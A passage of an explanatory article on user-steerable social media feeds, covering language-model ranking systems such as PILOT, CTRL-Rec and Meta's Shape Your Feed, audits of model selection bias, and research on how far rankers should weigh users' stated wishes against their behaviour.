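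The worst failures came from requests that the system lacked the data to meet. One participant asked for people in their area and for accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had no data on locations or the participant's network, but it suggested sources anyway, and the resulting feed felt overwhelming and full of strangers. Other participants could see which preference a post matched but not which source it came from, so they didn't know what to remove.

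El Malki and colleagues don't expect a large platform to copy their design, because running a large model on every post is slow and expensive. A feed with ten full sources starts with 1,000 posts, and the model has to rate each one for a single user's feed.

### Rules the user can read

Goyal and colleagues' system, PILOT, uses a language model to propose ranking rules but not to rank the posts. When a user types a request, GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, converts it into at most eight proposed rules, each with a reason of no more than 15 words. Nothing changes until the user accepts a proposal. Under the prompt's conventions, "less X" becomes a negative weight, "no X" a filter that removes matching posts, and "only X" a filter that keeps only posts matching X. Weights run from −3 to +3. For the dog-and-Arsenal instruction, a user might see +2 for dogs, +2 for Arsenal and an exclusion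 for politics.

Ordinary software then applies the rules. It removes excluded posts and sorts the rest by a priority score:

priority = W − g × ln(2 + age in hours)

W is the sum of the weights that a post matches, and ln is the natural logarithm, so a post loses priority quickly in its first hours and more slowly after that. The number g sets how much age matters. PILOT offers three values: 2.8 ("Fresh first"), 1.8 ("Balanced") and 0.5 ("Timeless"). An Arsenal post with a weight of +2 ranks above an unrelated one-hour-old post until the Arsenal post is about four hours old on "Fresh first", about seven hours old on "Balanced" and almost a week old on "Timeless". The effect of a +2 weight therefore depends heavily on a setting elsewhere in the menu, which may be part of why some participants found weights arbitrary.

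The same posts, rules and time always give the same order, and the software records which rules affected each post. PILOT builds its explanations from that record, so they always match what the ranker did. A language model that explains its own rating may instead give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the rating.

The model still has some influence through topic labels. Rules can match exact words or meanings. To match meanings, GPT-4o mini gives each post up to five topic tags. The system converts the tags and the user's term into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and accepts a match when a tag's embedding is similar enough to the term's. If the model doesn't tag the sponsor protest as political, the post may stay in the feed despite a rule excluding politics.

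Exclusions require a closer match than other rules, with a similarity of at least 0.50 instead of 0.45 and a clearer lead over the other tags in the pool. Goyal and colleagues chose this because users can see a post that a broad rule wrongly lets in, but not one that it wrongly hides. Bonsai's prompt instead has GPT-4o exclude anything that relates to a forbidden topic at all. Someone who wants nothing distressing after a bereavement would probably prefer Bonsai's strictness. A fan who merely finds politics dull would lose more from it, since the feed could hide Arsenal news that touches on sponsors or stadium planning without the fan noticing.

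One participant's feed emptied after they excluded a dietary term by keyword, and the posts came back when they switched the same rule to inferred matching, which goes by meaning. But topic tags don't describe a post's genre or mood. A participant who wanted opinion writing realised that a keyword wouldn't find it, because "no one's going to officially say the word op-ed". The instruction "nothing distressing" has the same problem, because a tag such as "injury" would catch both the news of the striker's torn ligament and a cheerful report of the striker's return to training.

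### What more control did for trust

Ten participants compared PILOT's three versions, rating each one after using it. The sources and ranker stayed the same, so the differences in their ratings come from the controls.

| Participants out of ten who agreed that ... | Buttons only | Filters, requests and a visible list added | Weights, matching by meaning and explanations added |
|---|---|---|---|
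| they could predict the effect of a change | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| they trusted the tool to interpret them correctly | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| the controls got in the way of reading | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Trust was lowest in the middle version, which showed users their rules but not their effects. One participant found a filter that matched nothing and said that without this information "you just start piling on filters". The fullest version showed how many posts each rule affected and how much of the pool was hidden. Participants liked these totals far more than the explanations under individual posts, which five of the ten said they would open only when something looked wrong.

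Effort didn't rise steadily with the number of controls. Four participants rated a simpler version as more demanding than one with more controls, because they spent more time repairing mistakes. People seem to use "effort" largely to mean uncertainty about whether a change will work.

With ten people, a difference of two or three votes proves little, and the order of the versions mattered. Everyone tried the buttons first. Of the five who then used the middle version before the fullest, three preferred the middle one. Of the five who used them in the reverse order, four preferred the fullest, and most of them named something they missed once it was gone. Goyal and colleagues read this as a possible sign of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoyed gaining it.

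Users also accumulate readable rules and old reactions that no longer match what they want. Goyal and colleagues call the resulting upkeep "preference debt". One participant expected to spoil their feed with hasty button presses and then return every couple of days to clean it up. A platform could reduce this upkeep by flagging rules that match nothing or contradict each other, and by letting temporary rules expire.

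### Compressing the model's judgments

Bonsai and PILOT both work on small pools. PILOT keeps at most 2,000 posts from five sources. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) is meant to let a request affect which items a system fetches from millions, which is too many to ask a language model about each one.

Their answer is distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce a large model's answers. The large model first rates many combinations of user, request and item. Two smaller models then learn to turn requests and items into embeddings whose product comes close to those ratings:

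v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

Here v is how satisfied user u would be with item i, given request r. The function f turns the user and request into one list of numbers, and g turns the item into another. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled entries, but this example uses only two, the first for dogs and the second for politics. The request "dogs, no politics" might become (0.9, −0.5), while a dog video might become (0.8, 0.0) and a political argument (0.1, 0.9). The dog video scores 0.9 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.0 = 0.72, and the political argument scores 0.9 × 0.1 + (−0.5) × 0.9 = −0.36.

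This method is efficient because g(i) doesn't depend on the request, so a platform can compute it once for each item, store it and use it for everyone. When a user writes a new request, the system computes one embedding, and the rest is multiplication, which computers do very quickly. Carroll and colleagues estimate that, for ten million items and 1,000 requests at once, this is at least 100 million times as efficient as having the language model score each item.

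The system was trained on 220,000 simulated preferences generated from MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated requests of ten kinds, from "need something short" to "horror from the 1990s but not zombies", and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored how well films matched them. No person approved any of these matches, so the system learned from a language model's estimates of what would satisfy a request.

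The platform multiplies the resulting score by the control weight and adds it to its usual sum. Carroll and colleagues got better results when they converted predicted engagement and the request score into ranks before combining them. They suspect this helped because the raw scores had very different distributions, a problem the Borda count also avoids.

They first tested the system on simulated users, in a "reachability" experiment. They picked two MovieLens users at random and tried to bring the first user's ten recommendations close to the second's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. Gemini then wrote up to three rounds of requests, comparing the results with the target each time. These requests closed 30% to 45% of the gap that remained after the best filters. Gemini could see the target list, whereas real users have only a rough idea of what they want, so the result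 is evidence of what a skilled and patient user could reach.

The second test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each spent eight minutes using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. Half started with each version.

| Measure | With written requests | Filters only | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
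| Ease of control (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | No |
| Recommended films already seen | 5% | 15% | Yes |

Participants felt more in control without noticeably more effort, and they saw fewer films they already knew. The result for "Interested" clicks, which Carroll and colleagues treat as likes, is weaker than it looks because a test of nineteen people in a half-hour session could easily miss a real loss or gain. It also can't show how engagement changes over months, which is what a platform cares about.

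CTRL-Rec ranked films, not social posts. Carroll and colleagues chose films because they could find no public collection of social posts that was large, current and linked to engagement data. A film stays the same for decades, and the language models' training data probably included a good deal about most of these films. A social post may be ten minutes old and six words long, with a joke that depends on the picture, but CTRL-Rec handled only text. Each new post would also need an embedding within minutes, and no one has shown that the distilled scores would be as accurate for new posts.

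Even with films, the method can run out of good matches and fill the list with the next nearest. In an example without any viewing history, the request "Movies with a green ogre" returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. Loose matches do little harm in a list of films, but in a feed the nearest match to a funny dog video may be a video of a dog getting hurt.

### What the methods cost, and how Meta combines them

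The table shows roughly how much work a model would have to do on a hypothetical platform where one million users have each written an instruction. Each user has a pool of 2,000 posts, and the pools together contain ten million different posts. The figures assume that users share the stored tags and embeddings.

| Method | Work on the posts | Work on the instructions | When one user edits an instruction |
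|---|---|---|---|
| Score every post | 2 billion ratings | 1 million plans | Up to 2,000 new ratings |
| Write rules | 10 million posts to tag | 1 million requests to convert | One conversion |
| Distil the scores | 10 million embeddings | 1 million embeddings | One embedding |

Scoring every post is the most flexible method, because the model can consider any wish that a single post can satisfy. But it takes 200 times as much work on the posts in this example, so it makes sense to use a large model at the end, after methods that need less computation have cut the pool to a few dozen posts.

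*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Meta that accepts text, voice commands and taps on suggested reasons under a post. A language model turns each request into an entry in a lasting written profile of the user. It also merges duplicates, strengthens subjects that keep coming up, deletes older entries that the new one contradicts and adds related interests.

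If the request includes a new interest, the system searches for matching posts in the background and stores the most promising ones. When the user opens the feed, it mixes some of these with the posts that the normal ranker has selected. A language model then scores the mixed list against the profile, with positive numbers for posts the user wants and negative ones for posts they don't. The system drops everything below a threshold and sorts the rest by

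final score = α × fit with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

where α plays the part of the control weight. Top posts can carry a short explanation that the user asked for more of the topic.

In this design, a request for more of a topic, such as "more Arsenal", starts a search, so it can bring in posts that the engagement ranker would never have chosen. A request for less, such as "less politics", only lowers or removes posts already retrieved, which can leave too few posts to fill the feed.

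Xu and colleagues report that the scoring model was 98.85% accurate in offline tests, and that relevance and users' sentiment improved in experiments on live traffic. The accuracy figure isn't directly comparable with Bonsai's 70% because the two measure different things. Xu and colleagues tested one component's verdicts on whether posts fit a profile, while Bonsai's annotators judged the posts that reached the feed, which also reflected errors from every earlier stage. A feed can be poor even with an almost perfect scoring model if the search retrieves the wrong posts.

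Merging requests into one profile seems wiser than keeping a growing list. In *SteerEval* (2026), a language model added new requests to a written profile either by rewriting the whole profile or by adding text to the end. Rewriting shifted the ranking about 1.4 times as far when the user wanted more of something, and about 1.9 times as far when they wanted less. Stronger wording also produced larger shifts. But rewriting gradually replaces the user's words with the model's. When the system adds interests that seem related, the profile of someone who asked for Arsenal may come to list the whole Premier League. Users need to be able to read and correct the profile for the same reason that PILOT's users needed to see their rules.

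### What models choose when the instruction leaves room

No instruction settles every choice. If 300 posts qualify as Arsenal news and the feed has room for twenty, a language model's own leanings can determine which twenty it selects. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) measured these leanings in *Polarization by Default* by giving models posts to choose from with no information about any user.

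They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each trial tested listwise selection: a model received 100 posts in one prompt and picked ten. The prompts differed only in their opening line. One began with just "Rank these posts". The others asked for posts that were interesting to a general audience, likely to be popular, likely to get engagement, informative, or likely to provoke debate. Three models, three platforms and six prompts make 54 combinations, with 100 trials each. The paper's headline figure of 540,000 is the number of posts given to the models, which picked 54,000 of them.

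The models chose posts that were more polarizing on average than the pool under almost every prompt. On a polarization scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.231 when the models were prompted for debate and 0.149 when they were prompted for information. The prompt "Rank these posts", which gave no objective, still produced the second-largest difference, 0.208.

Polarization explained about 5.5% of the variation in which posts the models chose, more than any other feature but still a small share. The same classifier also supplied both the polarization scores and the topic labels, and the two are closely correlated. Posts from X had an average polarization score of 0.45, and 45% of them were about news and social concerns. The figures were 0.80 and 78% for Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% for Reddit. Part of the models' apparent tendency to choose divisive posts may therefore be a tendency to choose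 news over everyday life, though either is a problem for someone who wants a feed of friends and dogs. With the bare prompt, the share of news among the chosen X posts was 35 percentage points higher than in the pool, and the share of diary-like posts was 24 points lower.

The toxicity of the selected posts depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Asking for engaging posts raised their average toxicity by 0.095, while asking for informative posts lowered it by 0.087. The pool averaged about 0.13. Toxicity changed much more with Claude and Gemini than with GPT-4o Mini. So a single line that the designer writes around a user's instruction can make the feed more or less toxic, even if the user's own words stay the same.

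On X, Pagan and colleagues also looked at the authors' politics. Left-leaning authors wrote 18% of the posts in the pool and right-leaning authors 43%, but among the selected posts the left-leaning share was nine points higher and the right-leaning share about four points lower. The models received only the text of the posts, so the tilt must come from what left- and right-leaning authors tend to write about or how they write it. It almost disappeared with a prompt for popular posts and reached nearly 17 points with a prompt for debate. The political labels are less reliable than the other measures, because two other language models inferred them from profiles and posts for just 279 authors, and more than a third of the posts came from authors they couldn't classify.

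The audit doesn't show how strong these leanings would be in a feed with a personal instruction. A detailed instruction leaves the model less to decide, and Bonsai's method of rating posts one at a time might produce different preferences from the audit's method of choosing ten out of a hundred. Pagan and colleagues also cut posts off after 200 characters, and the companies have since released newer models. Still, Bluesky's Attie runs on Claude, and people who ask it for "news" or "interesting posts" leave the model almost as much to decide as the bare prompt did.

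## Weighing what people say against what they do

Even when a ranker scores every post correctly against an instruction, its builder must decide how much those scores should count. Suppose a user asks for long history videos, gets some, and still spends most of the evening watching strangers argue. That viewing could show what the person enjoys, or it could equally be the habit they wrote the instruction to break. The control weight expresses the builder's decision as a number, and a platform that accepts no instructions has in effect set it to zero.

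### Two selves and one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, assuming the guest enjoyed them. But the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

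Their model splits the user into two selves. One is reflective, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. The other is impulsive. When a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next post before the reflective self has considered leaving. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the same time.
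- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user stays for as long as posts keep hooking the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average. These extra posts bring no benefit and cost W each. So:

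posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p makes the visit longer and the benefit smaller. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it doesn't open it if it expects the benefit to be negative. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
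| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce visits of ten posts, though one gives the user the largest benefit in the table and the other gives none. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If the platform can change only moreishness, it will raise p to 0.833, because visits keep getting longer up to that point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the most engaging feed always gives the user exactly zero benefit. If the feed becomes slightly more moreish, the user quits, and the platform sees no earlier drop in engagement to warn it.

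The argument holds even if the platform isn't greedy. The platform in the model aims to make its users happy and fails because it treats viewing as approval. A charity that built a browser extension to rerank the feed from the same data would make the same mistake.

Engagement is still a good guide when no posts are very moreish and all have roughly the same value. A post can be both moreish and valuable, like a history video that is also very funny, so removing everything moreish would make some feeds worse. Engagement can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse. For example, a ten-part tutorial keeps people longer than the short one that would have answered their question.

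Judging by the model, the history videos also don't have to take over the whole feed. When a feed mixes two kinds of post, its p, q and v are the weighted averages of theirs. Suppose the quarrels have a p of 0.9 and the history videos a p of 0, with everything else as in the starting feed. A feed of only quarrels would drive this user away. If half the posts are history videos, p drops to 0.45, and the user views 5.8 posts for a benefit of 4.2, not far below the 5 that history alone would give. Most of the damage occurs when p is close to 1, so even a moderate share of what the user asked for removes much of it.

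This simplified theory assumes that posts arrive independently of each other and that users can judge what a visit is worth to them. Two cases in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* fit it reasonably well. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active overall. Both cases concern quality scores rather than instructions, but the delay matters for instructions too, because experiments to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, too short to detect a benefit that takes three months to appear.

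### What Twitter's users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked people whether they wanted the posts that engagement ranking had chosen for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed served as the baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow but not the ranker's inferences from their behaviour.

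Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one they said which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets they also judged the slant, any hostility towards the other political side, and how the tweet changed their view of each side.

The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how much the chronological tweets varied. A difference of 0.47 is therefore nearly half the typical variation.

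| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
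| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Engagement ranking left readers feeling more of every emotion measured, including sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankers for whether people come back. When GPT-4 judged the tweets in place of the readers, the overall pattern was the same.

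The last two rows matter most for the control weight. Across all tweets, people wanted the ranker's choices slightly more than the chronological ones, so their behaviour was a useful guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, it was a misleading one. This suggests using different control weights for different subjects, with stated wishes counting for more in politics than in, say, football. Facebook made a related change in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments or shares to rank political posts higher. Two other platforms at the workshop on non-engagement signals also had special ranking rules for political and health content.

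Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

Much of that improvement came from showing readers less of the other side. The new feed contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility aimed at the reader's own side, but about as much hostility aimed at the opponents. Given a choice, people seem to have rejected attacks on their own side while keeping those on their opponents. The new feed made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

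The researchers largely avoided this with a small change to the rule: when two tweets had the same score, they put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, so the tie-breaking rule has a lot of influence. It reflects the designer's preference rather than the user's, but it applies only where the user has expressed no preference between two tweets.

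The simulated feed is weaker evidence than the audit, because the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance and had only about twenty tweets per person to rank. Engagement ranking had picked about half of those tweets, so the set may have included few civil tweets from opponents. The participants were also younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats.

Participants were also judging tweets they had just read, whereas someone who writes "less anger" in an instruction box may be picturing an opponent's rant and not an ally's witty attack. A language model that applies the instruction evenly would remove both, and the user might miss the ally's post. So a feed built from written instructions could be less one-sided than the simulated one, but also less popular with its user.

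### What the control weight does to four posts

Suppose that the quarrel, post A, has an engagement score of 0.9 and an instruction score of 0.1, and that a good history documentary, post B, has 0.5 and 0.8. With the formula that Carroll and colleagues use, and w as the control weight, B overtakes A when

0.5 + 0.8w > 0.9 + 0.1w

which simplifies to 0.7w > 0.4, or w above about 0.57. Below that, the user has asked for history and still sees the quarrel first.

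Two more posts show what happens as w rises further. Post C is a two-hour recording of a history lecture with terrible sound. It fits the instruction very well, but this user would hardly ever watch it. Post D is a photo of the user's newborn niece, which the instruction didn't mention.

| Post | Engagement score | Instruction score | Total at w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
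| A: quarrel | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| B: documentary | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 5.30 |
| C: lecture, terrible sound | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 5.45 |
| D: newborn niece | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At a weight of zero, the instruction has no effect and the documentary comes third. At 1, the documentary leads, as the user wanted, but the niece's post falls to last. Above 4.5, the lecture overtakes the documentary, because only predicted engagement reflected the lecture's terrible sound in the formula. At a very high weight, the feed becomes a list of search results for "long history videos", and posts from friends and family or about any other interest rank far below them.

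No value of w can fix the problem with the niece's photo. A score of 0 may mean that the user doesn't want a post or never thought to mention it. A scale from −1 to +1, with 0 for posts the instruction doesn't cover, would separate the two cases. But with thousands of history videos in the pool, all scoring above 0, the photo can still end up far down the feed. A builder could instead reserve a share of the places, say one in three, for posts that fit the instruction and leave the rest to the ordinary ranker. Users would also find "a third of my feed" easier to understand than a weight of 0.57.

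The figure of 0.57 depends on both the scale of the scores and the formula. If the engagement scores were the chances of a reply, most would be close to zero, and the same weight would let the instruction outweigh everything else. In the version of the formula that Xu and colleagues describe at Meta, the two weights add up to 1, so the documentary would overtake the quarrel at an α of about 0.36. A platform that published its control weight without its formula and scales would therefore reveal very little.

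Platforms usually choose ranking weights by testing different values on different groups of users. If they keep the value that produces the most engagement, users' behaviour determines how much weight their instructions get, so an instruction can correct a user's habits only as far as those habits allow. Platforms could instead compare answers to surveys that ask people after a visit whether the time was well spent. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the model of Kleinberg and colleagues implies that the posts are valuable but also very moreish. Surveys are good for comparing whole feeds but poor for ranking single posts. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

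### Reasons to distrust what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say. People can say they want documentaries without watching any, and it sounds better than admitting they enjoy arguments. Researchers call this tendency to give respectable answers social desirability bias. It can affect the instructions people write for their feeds, particularly on Threads, where a "Dear Algo" request is a public post.

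Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid this bias. They first gave people aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. The same people then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they had not engaged more with such posts while scrolling.

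The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they had engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of post one coin or none. They interviewed only people with a gap and analyzed 20 interviews, so the study can describe how such people think but not how common they are. The researchers turned away only four people for having no gap, but this is weak evidence that nearly everyone has one, because a person who gave low-quality news one coin had hardly rejected it. Ten coins split evenly over eight posts comes to 1.25 each.

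In the interviews, each participant built a news feed from a pool of 15 posts for one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and explained each decision. Participants then compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement on Facebook. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and most participants found their own more satisfying. The participants' feeds were also about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, unlike the stated-preference feed in the Twitter study, although the researchers had deliberately included posts from both sides in the pool.

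People who curate for an invented person are less tempted to flatter themselves, but they may well be stricter about what a stranger should read than about what they want to watch themselves after work. Eleven of the 20 participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, and only five mentioned entertainment. Four produced something close to engagement ranking. Two of them did it on purpose, reasoning as a company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but picked attention-grabbing posts by mistake because they didn't know which American news sources were reliable.

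What people want also changes. One participant pointed out that "some days they might be feeling liberal, other days something else". An instruction someone wrote after a bad week may be wrong by the next one, while a ranker that follows behaviour adapts without a new instruction. And an instruction covers few of a person's interests, as in the example of the niece's photo. Carroll and colleagues say this limited coverage is why they keep engagement in the formula at all.

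More reflection doesn't always lead to more generous choices either. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and others in which ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group than engagement ranking did. In politics, Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people more from their own side. People may favor their own political side on reflection as well as by reflex, and if so, giving more weight to what they say will strengthen that preference.

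### Why behaviour is not neutral evidence either

The main reply to these objections is that behaviour partly depends on the feed that measures it, because people can only watch what the ranker shows them. A user who gets thirty quarrels and one history video will leave a long record of watching quarrels, and the ranker will then show more of them. One participant interviewed by Kim and colleagues had liked a single conspiracy theory post and then received a large number of them.

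*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect among 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also turned into sliders. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed, and the researchers checked which of those posts X's ranker was more likely to promote.

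The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The ranker's selection from those accounts went slightly against people's values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Some kinds of behaviour reflected people's values much better than others:

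| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement recorded, but Twitter's published weights were far higher for replies than for likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users reply to posts that offend their values, the ranker learns to show them more such posts, and they reply again. They haven't tested whether one step causes the next, and the engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people. Still, a platform could respond by giving less weight to replies and more to reposts, without using any written instructions. Builders have to decide which kinds of behaviour to trust, as well as how far to trust behaviour at all.

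Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives a philosophical reason why behaviour can't settle the question. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Brown distinguishes first-order desires, which are what people spontaneously want, from second-order desires, which are what they want to want. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes the craving would go away has both. Brown then imagines someone who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds. The viewer may want more like it. It may have caught their eye but left them indifferent, or wishing for the skipped video or something else. They may have been hate-watching it, or their spouse may have started talking to them while it played. The ranker records twelve seconds in every case, and no amount of such data can show which explanation is right, though a sentence from the user could.

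This argument shows that clicks don't reveal second-order desires, but not that every instruction does. Someone can type "show me that fight everyone is talking about" as impulsively as they would tap on it. An experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which Brown describes, gives better evidence that people mean what they say. They offered people limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without any reward for doing so, 78% set such limits and were still using them in the final weeks, and over 12 weeks screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. These people backed up a stated wish by accepting a restriction on their later behaviour. A ranker could likewise give more weight to an instruction that the user has renewed several times, or has asked the system to protect from later impulses, than to one typed once and forgotten.

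Brown also sees a danger in too much user control. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. She would probably not have asked for them. Brown proposes that the system describe the pattern it has found in the user's behaviour and ask whether they want more of it.

### Instructions that can be changed later

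In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, a collection of design proposals published in October, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping a log of everything a user has asked for. The user could change any instruction in the log, or press "up" or "down" beside it if the feed had reacted too weakly or too strongly. In effect, each instruction would have its own control weight, which the user would set by looking at the feed instead of choosing a number. The history fan could press "up" if quarrels still came first, and "down" if the niece had vanished from the feed.

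The log handles changing wishes better than a fixed expiry date does, because each instruction lasts until the user changes it. It is less useful against social desirability bias. A user who likes to think of themselves as a history enthusiast can leave a request for history documentaries in place for years while skipping every one. The log also needs upkeep, as PILOT's list of rules did.

Another proposal in the same collection, from Cheng and colleagues, would help with both problems. It would give users a regular summary of what they have viewed and engaged with, let them set goals, and adjust the feed according to the difference between their goals and their activity. Combined with the log, this would let the system show the history fan that quarrels took up most of last week's viewing and offer the choice to strengthen, weaken or drop the instruction. Some people would find that they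 like quarrels more than they expected and drop it, and the ranker could then follow their behaviour with their agreement. The choice would need careful wording, since a platform that earns money from viewing time has a reason to make dropping the instruction the easiest option.

No one has built or tested either proposal, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a reliable ranker of this kind could be hard to design. Most users would probably never open the log, so the platform's default weight would still determine whether they see the documentary or the quarrel.

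## Checking whether an instruction narrows what people see

The more weight a ranker gives an instruction relative to predicted engagement, the less room the feed has for posts the user didn't ask for. How much this matters depends on what the user asked to see less of. A tired user might write any of "less politics", "less anger" or "fewer posts from the other side", and each request removes different posts.

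### Less of a topic, a tone or a viewpoint

Suppose a council is about to close some residential streets to through traffic. A user who supports the plan has five posts about it in their candidate pool. The table shows what a ranker would do with them if it followed each instruction literally.

| Post | "No politics" (topic) | "Nothing angry" (tone) | "Nothing against the street plan" (viewpoint) |
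|---|---|---|---|
| The council announces that the user's street closes on Monday | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| An opponent argues calmly against the plan, with traffic counts | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| An opponent insults the plan's supporters | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| A supporter insults the plan's opponents | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| A furious opponent reports that an ambulance got stuck at a barrier | Removed | Removed | Removed |

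The topic request treats both sides alike, but it also hides the council's notice, so the user may only find out about the closure while driving.

The tone request removes insults from both sides and keeps the calm argument. It also removes the ambulance report, whose author is angry for a good reason. People with serious complaints often write angrily, so a strict tone filter may hide the posts that most need an answer.

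The viewpoint request keeps the supporter's insults and drops the traffic counts. Unlike the other two requests, it also makes the omission hard to notice. Someone who has excluded politics knows they are missing it, but if they exclude one side, they still see a lively discussion of the plan in which nobody seems to have a sensible objection.

A request to change a feed's tone can also be a request to hide opposing views. Tweet ratings collected by Milli and colleagues suggest that "less anger" may sometimes mean "less of the other side's anger". A language model can also filter one side too heavily if it recognises hostility more readily in that side's vocabulary. A builder can check for this by comparing the number of posts a tone request removes from each side with the number of hostile posts that side wrote.

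### What experiments on filter bubbles found

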